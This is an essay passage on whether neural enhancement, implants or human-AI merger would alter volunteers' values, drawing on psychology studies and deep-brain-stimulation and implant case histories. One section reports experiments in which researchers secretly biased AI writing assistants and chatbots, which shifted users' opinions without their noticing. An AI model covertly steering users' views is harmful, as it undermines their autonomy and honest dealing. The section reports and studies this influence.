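Later studies measured actual change by questioning the same people more than once. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used a survey of 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. The second time, they also predicted what their rating would be in ten years. About 38% correctly predicted how much their rating would change, 26% predicted too much change and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people did not show the illusion.

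Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that Harris and Busseri had relied too much on averages, which can stay level while individuals' life satisfaction rises and falls. When they looked at each person's change separately, they found that people underestimated it by about 0.15 points.

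That is small on a scale of 0 to 10, and it may be an overestimate. Someone whose satisfaction never changes may still answer 7 one year and 8 another, which would count as a change she failed to predict. Ellenberg's objection applies here too, because each person gave a single forecast. The survey also measured satisfaction, which can change without any change in what people care about.

The best evidence about values comes from *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017), which followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. It measured their personality and how important ten values were to them. Both groups changed more than they had predicted and more than they later remembered.

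The students were worst at foreseeing decline. On one personality measure, scored from 0 to 100, those whose scores fell over the year had predicted a gain of about 4 points but lost an average of 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 8 points and gained 13. The results for values were similar. Some of this is probably chance, since a student who rated herself unusually highly the first time would tend to score lower the next. But chance doesn't explain why the group predicted a gain of nearly 6 points and gained almost nothing.

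The participants were young people at a changeable time of life, and the researchers counted nearly any increase in a value's importance as an improvement. Still, the result suggests that researchers should ask a volunteer how the procedure could make her worse, as well as how it will change her, because she may not think of that possibility herself.

People can misjudge how they have changed, even after the fact. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, a 13-year study, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but thought they cared less than before. A volunteer who sincerely reports after enhancement that her priorities haven't changed could be making a similar mistake.

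The most recent large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought that personality changes less than almost anything else on the list. But in surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries, average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. This shows that people are wrong about how much personality changes in general. It doesn't show how well they predict their own future, and it isn't about values.

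Some people may also be reasonable to expect little change in themselves. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing but didn't expect this to continue, which is roughly how those traits develop on average. *The Psychologist* reports that the size of the illusion also differs between Japanese and American participants.

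So people probably underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the 2013 study suggested. These errors also concern ordinary life, where people can use their own past and their parents' lives as guides. A volunteer for radical enhancement would have neither, so her forecast would probably be worse, though no study has measured by how much.

### Which changes seem to threaten the self

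People don't mind all changes equally. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which parts of the mind matter most to identity. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. In one version, he recovers completely. In others, he can no longer recognize objects, loses his memories, loses his desires or loses his conscience. Participants then said how far they disagreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (he is definitely still Jim) to 7 (he definitely isn't):

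| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognize objects | 2.7 |
| His memories | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His conscience | 4.8 |

In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait. They thought that losing a moral trait would change a person by 61% on average, compared with 39% for losing a memory or remembered skill. In another experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years apart. They rated the change in him at 71% if he had become cruel, but only 39% if he had become better at planning ahead and 32% if he had become better at multitasking.

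People also tend to think that improvements would alter who they are less than declines would. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people to imagine 40 of their own characteristics changing and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would stop being themselves. On average, improvements scored 27 and declines 50. When the question didn't specify a direction, changes to morality scored highest, at 63, and changes to memories lowest, at 26.

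In a later experiment, 310 people each chose a characteristic they wanted to improve. The score for feeling less like themselves was 33 when people imagined the characteristic staying the same, but only 15 when they imagined it improving. Someone who badly wants to be cleverer may therefore feel less herself if she turns down an enhancement.

*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* discusses an objection by the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, who think these experiments confuse being the same person with being similar. People often say "he's a different person since the divorce" without meaning that the man they knew has died. Even when Jim lost his conscience, the average answer was less than one point past neutral. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* (Chen, Urminsky and Bartels, 2016) offers another explanation, that a change seems more disruptive if people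 think many of a person's other features depend on the one that changed.

The experiments show which changes people are likely to worry about when offered an enhancement, but they don't establish which theory of personal identity is true. Jim might have died in the scanner even if everyone in a survey agreed that the upload was still him.

### Why added intelligence looks safe

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin ran four studies asking healthy young people which hypothetical enhancement drugs they would take. People were much more willing to improve abilities they considered peripheral, such as memory, than traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort. According to Strohminger and Nichols, people were most reluctant to enhance empathy and kindness.

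The reluctance depended partly on advertising. When a slogan presented a drug as letting people be who they really were, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change peripheral ones. Volunteers' instincts may therefore not protect their values, since a company selling an implant could easily write such a slogan. However, the participants were only imagining the drugs and might have been more careful with a real one.

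Together, these findings suggest that people protect their moral character but think they can safely add to their intelligence. However, the experiments treat traits as separate. Strohminger and Nichols told participants that each pill would alter only one part of the mind, but a real procedure might alter several. A treatment labelled only as raising intelligence might also make a woman less patient with slower people, and she might accept it without thinking about her character.

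Chen and colleagues' explanation suggests that volunteers might consider a cognitive treatment as carefully as they would a drug for empathy if they learned that it could affect their motives. A consent form should therefore name the values that might change, even if researchers think the risk is small, because a volunteer told only that a treatment "improves reasoning" has no reason to ask about its effect on values.

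### Opinions that come from the software

People already work closely with AI systems that finish their sentences, and this can change their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favor one side. People tended to write what their assistant favored, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had also moved toward its position. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them.

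Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed up with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, using political issues such as the death penalty. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, and most users again didn't notice. The new information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the effect.

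Fisher and colleagues found something similar with chatbots in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Their 299 American participants moved toward a chatbot's political bias even when that bias went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

People and AI systems can also bias each other. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), asked people whether groups of faces were on average more happy or more sad. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the system then became more likely to choose "sad". A merged person and AI system would exchange judgments constantly, so a small bias in either could grow in both.

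These experiments provide only limited evidence about merger. They were short, and most of the opinions were about public issues that many people rarely think about. A nudge that changes someone's view of social media might not affect her love for her children. It is also unclear how long the shifts last, and a person might change her mind back after arguing with friends the next day.

But in other ways the experiments were easier for users than a merger would be, because the suggestions appeared on a screen, where users could see which words came from the software and reject them. In the merger Musk imagines, a person would experience the AI's ideas as her own. If most people miss the influence when they can see where the words come from, they would probably miss it more often when they can't.

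The failed warnings matter most for consent. A warning that an AI system may influence her opinions helps a volunteer decide whether to accept the risk, but it may not help her resist the influence afterwards. She would need protection that doesn't depend on her noticing the influence, such as regular periods without the device or tests of her views by people who don't use it.

### Who says yes to a brain chip or an upload

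In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports that only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. 20% said they would want a chip themselves, and 78% said they wouldn't.

People were much more positive about medical uses, with 77% favoring chips that would help paralyzed people move and 64% favoring chips to counter mental decline in old age. For enhancement, 59% said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. This fits the ethical case for keeping enhancement reversible, though many respondents may not have considered that someone changed by a chip might not want to turn it off.

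Pew's poll predates Neuralink's first human implant by more than two years, so it is better as a baseline than as a measure of current opinion. The wording also matters. When Pew asked a differently worded question in 2016, 32% said they would want a chip. One version of the question, quoted in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (Tubig and Klein 2024), described the benefit as "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". A respondent who imagines only that benefit is answering a different question from one who also imagines surgery, subscription fees or a change in character. Someone who would refuse a chip for her own benefit might still accept one to help prevent an AI catastrophe.

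There has been less polling on mind uploading, but the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied who approves of it in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018). Across four studies, 952 participants read stories about transferring a person's mind to an artificial medium. Science fiction fans were more approving, while people easily disgusted by sexual matters were less so. People who feared death and people who condemned suicide were also more accepting, presumably because they saw uploading as a way to avoid dying. Some of them might withdraw their approval if they thought the scan would kill them.

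A later paper from the same group, *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), found higher approval among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. Approving of a technology in a questionnaire is different from volunteering for it, and a correlation across a large group is weak evidence about any one person in it. But a programme that gave great power to uploaded volunteers, and took whoever was keenest, might select a higher proportion of manipulative people than in the general population. It would need to screen volunteers for character, and manipulative people may be good at passing such tests.

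### When people try to picture it

Surveys record people's answers but not whether they could picture what they were agreeing to. The philosopher Paul Tubig and the neurologist Eran Klein examined this more closely by interviewing people at risk of dementia, all of whom had a parent, sibling or child with the condition. The interviewees had seen what losing mental abilities is like, so they seemed well placed to think about gaining them. They watched short videos about imaginary brain implants. One implant would improve short-term memory enough for a user to remember a long grocery list without writing it down, perhaps better than anyone she knew.

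The participants could usually discuss whether such implants were ethical, but some struggled when the interviewers asked how they would experience having one. They asked for technical details, or compared the implants to hearing aids, pacemakers and gadgets from science fiction films. One participant said it would be "cool" to get back the mind they had at 20, but said of going beyond that level, "I have no idea what that would be like."

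Tubig and Klein consider two explanations. The videos may have left out helpful information, in which case better descriptions would solve the problem. Or enhancement may be a transformative experience in Paul's sense, so that no description would be enough. They find the second explanation plausible for some enhancements, but still consider the interviews useful because people who have lived alongside dementia know a lot about why memory matters.

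The interviews can't show which of the two is right. The findings were early, and Tubig and Klein don't report how many people had trouble. Something can also be hard to imagine without being transformative. Many people can't picture living on a submarine, but a few weeks aboard might not change them much. A useful test would be to give some participants far more information, including conversations with people who have exceptional memories, and see whether they still struggled.

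Still, the device in the video was modest compared with merger or emulation. If some thoughtful people couldn't picture having a better short-term memory, researchers shouldn't assume that a volunteer who says she wants to share her thoughts with an AI system can picture doing so.

In a Pew survey, 20% of American adults said they would want a brain chip, but this wasn't consent, because no doctor had explained the risks to them or checked that they understood, and saying yes committed them to nothing. Some would probably refuse once they learned more, and some who said no might accept. The 78% who said no were responding to the chip Pew described, so their answers don't show whether they would refuse a safer device or one offered for a different reason.

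## What has happened to people with brain implants

The people in Pew's survey were judging an imaginary chip, but at least 200,000 people already live with some kind of neural implant, according to the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021). These people are the closest thing there is to volunteers for enhancement or merger. They agreed to an operation before they knew what living with the device would be like. The device then changed their brain activity or gave them new information about their brains, and some of them came to judge it very differently than they had expected.

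Most of the research is about deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes send continuous current to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. The electrodes often go into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) explains that the part of this structure that deals with movement lies next to parts that deal with thinking and emotion. If an electrode is slightly out of place, or the current spreads, the treatment can affect the patient's mood or judgment. Doctors can then change the settings, switch the stimulator off or move the electrode. Researchers can also compare the same person with the current on and off, which they couldn't do with edited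 brain cells or an emulation.

### What the follow-up studies measured

Studies of personality after DBS have had conflicting results. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe an early study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and got worse in another 35%, and 62.5% had moderate to severe problems with social adjustment. The team that ran it did another study with a different questionnaire and found no change in personality, but improvements in depression, anxiety and quality of life. Another team found more apathy, disinhibition and trouble with planning, but its sample didn't represent patients in general.

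The 35% figures also show that averages can hide changes in personality, as they can with life satisfaction. If as many patients improve as get worse, and by about the same amount, a study that reported only the average would find that DBS does not change personality.

According to Kenneally, a French study from 2006 found that two years after otherwise successful operations, 65% of patients had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect was as good as before and their anxiety was no worse. One patient felt like RoboCop, under remote control. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who has interviewed many people with implants, suspects that some of these couples had built their relationship around the illness. A woman who has nursed her husband for ten years, for example, may find that the marriage no longer works once he can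 look after himself. In that case the recovery caused the trouble, and an effective drug might have had the same result.

Comparing DBS patients with patients who got better by other means can help separate the two explanations. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, studied 17 patients with DBS and 15 who received medication through a pump, and asked both the patients and their close relatives to rate any change in personality. If only the DBS patients had changed, the surgery or the current would be the more likely cause. The relatives' ratings are useful because people often misjudge how they have changed. But the sample was small, and all the ratings relied on memory. Scharfenort and colleagues still described the effect of DBS on personality as unclear, nearly three decades after American regulators first approved the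 treatment.

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, overspending or preoccupation with sex. In most of the studies reviewed in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020), fewer patients were diagnosed with one of these disorders after DBS than before it. However, patients often take less medication after the operation, which may explain the improvement. Studies that avoid this problem by comparing patients with the stimulator on and off have had mixed results.

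Some patients become much more impulsive. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* includes the case of a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery, began attacking hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current, and his doctors eventually controlled it with an antipsychotic drug. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, an interview study, a few patients and family members described people becoming irritable, euphoric, withdrawn or more selfish. Some of these changes went away within a few months, but others lasted.

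Very few researchers have asked about values. Kubu and colleagues came closest, by asking Parkinson's patients before DBS surgery what they hoped to do afterwards, such as keep working or go to a grandson's football games. Within three months of surgery, most patients had changed how they ranked their goals. Their ranking of symptoms to treat changed as those symptoms improved. For example, a man whose tremor has gone may start to worry about his balance. Their ranking of activities changed less, and these changes had no significant link to how much DBS had helped with the activities. Kubu and colleagues concluded that DBS had not changed what patients valued most.

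That conclusion is probably right for most of these patients, but the evidence for it is indirect. The current could have affected someone's priorities without helping them do anything, so it could have had an effect even if priorities and benefits weren't linked. The goals were also broad, so they could miss some changes. For example, a man who had become colder might still want to go to his grandson's games.

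In a pilot study, the same team asked 34 patients whether their personality had changed. Many thought that Parkinson's disease had changed it, mostly for the worse. Fewer thought that DBS had, mostly for the better. In a later study, patients waiting for DBS expected it to bring them closer to how they had been before the disease. A volunteer for radical enhancement would be getting a new self rather than hoping to recover an old one.

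### A dispute about thin evidence

In 2018, Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that ethicists had exaggerated the danger that DBS would change a patient's personality, identity or autonomy. Hundreds of papers discussed this danger, so the three went through more than 1,500 articles to see how much evidence supported it. According to a summary by Kubu and colleagues, only 21 of 64 empirical papers had identified personality changes, and Gilbert's team thought that only 8 of those provided significant evidence.

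One worry is that patients might refuse a good treatment because ethicists have exaggerated the danger that it will change their personality. *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* found that before surgery, about 10% of patients had feared such a change, and that the fear commonly faded after a longer talk with a clinician.

But a lack of good evidence for a change is not good evidence that nothing changed. The 43 papers that reported no personality change are reassuring only if their methods would have detected one. In their reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues add that some trial designs are much more useful than others for investigating such changes. Their subtitle says that the bubble should be deflated but not burst.

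Kubu and colleagues largely agreed with Gilbert's team, but added that many reported changes of personality are side effects that doctors can fix. They quoted a patient who said "I wasn't me" on a day when a doctor had turned up the current. The patient added, "With [DBS] I knew what it was, so I knew it was fixable," whereas drugs "creep up on you". Kubu and colleagues take personality to mean enduring patterns of feeling, behavior and thought, so they don't count an effect as a change of personality if it disappears when a doctor changes a setting.

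This distinction makes sense in a clinic, but it is less reassuring if you plan to give an enhanced person a great deal of power. A guardian of human values who stopped caring about other people for even one week could do enormous harm, whatever psychologists called the change. Doctors also rely on somebody telling them that something is wrong. This patient did, but others may like how they feel. "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down", one of the replies to Gilbert's team, is a set of interviews by Mosley and colleagues about psychiatric symptoms after DBS.

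In psychiatric illness, a change in the person may be the purpose of the treatment. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might spend hours a day washing her hands and hate doing it. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, quieting obsessive thoughts can leave patients freer to act on what they want, so a change that would be a side effect in Parkinson's disease may be part of recovery in OCD. *Becoming more oneself?*, based on interviews with 18 OCD patients, discusses how hard it is to say what counts as a personality change when the illness has shaped the personality for years. If a patient wanted to lose her obsessions before the operation, she endorsed that change, even if her family says she is a different person.

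Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020) answered their critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*. They still called unintended changes a critical ethical concern, and said that researchers need better ways to measure them and to find out whether DBS alone causes them. This put their position fairly close to their critics'. Most people who have DBS for Parkinson's disease probably don't undergo a large, lasting change in what they care about, since doctors and families would have noticed by now. But a modest loss of patience or kindness could easily have gone unmeasured.

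### Choosing between two states

In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who could compare how he was with his brain stimulator on and off. With it on, he could move reasonably well but was manic, and drugs didn't control the mania. With it off, he was calm and clear-headed but couldn't leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that let him move without mania, so he would have to live either in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on or in a nursing home with it off.

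The doctors believed he couldn't give informed consent while manic, as *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* also notes. They therefore asked him to choose while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on and went to the psychiatric hospital.

If they had asked him while he was manic and he had said he wanted to stay that way, his answer would have been weak evidence of what he wanted, because the current might have produced the approval as well as the mania. But he gave his approval when the current wasn't affecting his judgment. He also knew more about his options than Paul's would-be vampire does, since he had already lived in both states, though he may not have remembered the mania accurately, and mania can be enjoyable while it lasts. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he might have felt more authentic with the stimulator on, but this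 is speculation, because no testimony from him supports it.

The case is a good model for consent to a change that affects a person's judgment, but it depended on being able to switch the implant off. Doing so let the doctors restore the patient's competence to decide, and they could in principle do it again to ask whether he still agreed. Nobody could do this for a volunteer whose brain cells had been permanently edited. The patient was also choosing between two bad lives, so his choice doesn't show that he wanted to be manic. And he chose to be manic in a hospital, where other people would look after him and limit the damage he could do.

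A woman who wrote to Gilbert in 2013 fared worse. She had joined a trial of DBS for depression, and after the operation she felt detached from herself and became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought she hadn't yet had the chance to feel its full benefits. They told her she wasn't competent to decide, although Gilbert found her long emails coherent and rational. He thought that removing the device against her will might violate her human rights. She stopped writing after a year, and he could never find her.

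Gilbert had only the patient's side of the story, and a person can write a lucid email and still be in danger. But her case shows what can happen when a patient and her doctors disagree about whether the device has damaged her judgment. The doctors could have switched the stimulator off for a while and asked her again, but she had severe depression, and her judgment might have been no better with it off.

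### "It became me"

Rita Leggett, an Australian who had lived with epilepsy since early childhood, gave the clearest account of feeling that she had merged with a machine. She never knew when the next seizure would come. During one, she fell down some stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. After another violent seizure, people suspected her teenage sons of beating her.

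In 2010, when Leggett was 49, her neurologist asked whether she would like to be one of 15 people to test an implant made by NeuroVista, a Seattle company. She didn't hesitate. A surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain and connected it to a unit in her chest, which sent the recordings to a device she carried with her. Computers learned to recognize the pattern of her brain activity before a seizure. When the pattern appeared, the device showed a red light, usually early enough for her to take a drug that prevented the seizure. Kenneally reports that the system worked remarkably well for three of the ten people who completed the trial, including Leggett.

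The implant only read signals from her brain, as Neuralink's cursor implant does, and never sent current into it, but she felt it had made her a new person. "We became one," she told Kenneally. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 recipients, including a woman they call Patient 6, who is evidently Leggett. She said the device felt "like an alien at first" and then became part of her. With it, she said, she could bathe and bake safely and make her own decisions. A device that only reads signals can change how a person sees herself because it gives her information she then acts on.

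Nobody had told her to expect this, and it would have been hard to describe to her beforehand. But her consent looks sound. She wanted to stop being at the mercy of her seizures, and the device gave her that, so her earlier self would probably have approved of what she became. However, she had also said that "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues took as a sign that she might be overestimating her abilities. A user's delight in a device is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't impaired her judgment.

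NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million. If the battery failed or the wound became infected, there would be no company to help, so Leggett's implant had to come out. She told Kenneally that everyone involved had been sympathetic and had let her keep it for as long as possible, but Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that the company dismissed her objections. Her new husband asked her neurologist whether there was any way to save it. Nobody offered her counseling afterwards.

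In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook draw on six years of interviews with one participant and describe her lasting trauma after her implant was removed. They argue that the company deprived her of abilities she had gained through the device, and that this may have infringed her rights. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (2024) concludes that sponsors have a duty to maintain an implant that has become important to a patient's agency and sense of self.

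Research ethics gives participants a right to stop, but Leggett needed to be able to keep using her device. More than six years after she lost it, Kenneally asked her about it, and she began to cry and said, "I miss my device." She kept some of what she learned from the device and can now recognize the odd feeling that comes before a seizure. She takes a pill when she notices it and no longer has seizures. She said she would love to have another implant. Her approval has lasted for years without the device, which makes it more convincing than praise from someone still using one.

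### The same device, and the opposite reaction

Hannah Galvin joined the NeuroVista trial at 22. She had been a dancer until epilepsy interrupted her career, and she coped by treating her seizures as brief absences from her real life. The implant made this impossible because its warning light flashed constantly. She was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and she became depressed.

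The device was working properly, so a consent form that listed possible malfunctions wouldn't have helped her. She needed to know how she would feel about learning the truth. Gilbert and colleagues' Patient 3 had a very similar experience. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and the device made her feel sick all the time instead of only during a seizure. Gilbert and colleagues suggest it may be right not to implant people who already struggle with how an illness affects their self-image, at least until researchers know more. In a separate study of 17 people with DBS, those who felt most alienated by their illness before the operation also felt most estranged from themselves after it.

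Galvin's case also shows that reports made during a trial can be wrong. When a journalist asked about the trial, she said her life was fine. "I was too young to tell the truth," she later told Kenneally. She complained to people at NeuroVista but felt they didn't take her seriously. When surgeons removed the implant, she was enormously relieved. Removal restored Galvin's sense of self but took away another woman's, so being able to stop matters a great deal to some patients, but a rule that every device must come out at the end of a trial would harm others.

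Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six recipients. Four felt more confident or in control, one mostly ignored the device, and one, Patient 3, felt she had lost control. A description of the average recipient would not have prepared either Leggett or Galvin for her own experience.

### Neuralink's first recipients

Noland Arbaugh became the first person with a Neuralink implant on January 28, 2024. An accident at a lake in 2016 had left him paralyzed from the neck down, and for eight years he used a stick in his mouth to operate a screen. "I just draw in resources," he told Vance, "and give nothing out." He first heard of Neuralink when a friend phoned to say that the company was looking for volunteers.

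He wanted to play video games again and to help other people with paralysis. He also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, which is close to Paul's suggestion that a person might choose an experience to discover what it is like. These are good reasons, and most of them concern things he could picture, because he had used his hands until he finished college. Having his skull opened didn't bother him much, but he worried about how his mother would suffer if something went wrong. He also accepted that the first implant would probably be the worst one the company ever made.

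Neuralink disclosed in May 2024 that some of the threads had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, which reduced his control of the cursor until engineers changed the software. Like Leggett, he depended on a company to keep the benefits of his implant, but Neuralink was still operating and could fix the problem.

He seems glad that he volunteered. "Through Neuralink, I found work," he writes on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, adding that the sentence almost brought him to tears. Alex, the second recipient, says on the same page that the implant lets him push the limits of what he can create. The accompanying photograph shows him using a robot arm to write on a whiteboard. Both men wanted abilities they had lost and now praise the device for restoring some of them, so there is no sign that their standards have changed. But Neuralink uses the page to recruit volunteers and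 would have little reason to quote a recipient who regretted the operation.

Neuralink is also testing whether an implant can turn imagined speech into audible words. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that it can play them in a version of the patient's voice from before the illness, but peer-reviewed results have not yet been published.

Casey Harrell is the best-documented recipient of a speech implant. He has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and received his implant from a team at the University of California, Davis, not from Neuralink. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he has used it independently every day for two years and works full time. His two years of daily use are better evidence of endorsement than a quotation on a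 company's website, because he could have stopped at any time by leaving the device off. But although he is free to stop, he would lose his easiest way of speaking.

### Why patients can't stand in for healthy volunteers

All these people were ill or disabled, and they judged their devices against a life with seizures, paralysis or severe depression. A healthy person would start out much better off, so a personality change that Leggett found well worth it might not be worth it to them. Parkinson's disease also damages brain regions involved in emotion and judgment, and it keeps getting worse after surgery. When a patient becomes apathetic three years later, it can be very hard to tell whether the electrodes or the disease is responsible.

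The groups with the newest devices are also too small to rule out rare harms. Neuralink had a little over 30 recipients in November 2026. Suppose that an implant seriously altered the values of 5% of the people who received it. The chance that 30 recipients would all escape is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

There would be about a one in five chance of a perfect record, even if researchers had checked everyone's values carefully. A 5% risk might be acceptable to someone who can't move, but it would be alarming in a programme that planned to give its volunteers control over powerful AI.

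So many people have older devices that even rare harms can seem common. If only one in a thousand of the 200,000 people with implants had undergone a disturbing change of character, there would be 200 such people, more than enough for a large number of papers in ethics journals. Writers also return to the most striking cases. Leggett's story has appeared in scientific papers, a magazine feature and newspaper articles, and a reader who didn't recognize her could easily count her several times.

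But bad results can also go unreported. Gilbert sometimes stops hearing from patients whose implants worked poorly, and he knows of several who killed themselves. He says companies don't have to publish the results of failed trials. These two distortions may not cancel out.

The largest gap is that no device yet joins a person's reasoning to an AI system. The current in DBS can change someone's mood, but it doesn't convey an argument or a plan. NeuroVista's software used machine learning, but it only showed Leggett how likely she was to have a seizure. Speech implants come a little closer. Their software typically uses a language model to choose between words that fit the brain signals about equally well, so it slightly influences what the user says. But the user can read the sentence and reject it, and no patient has lived with a device whose suggestions feel like the patient's own thoughts.
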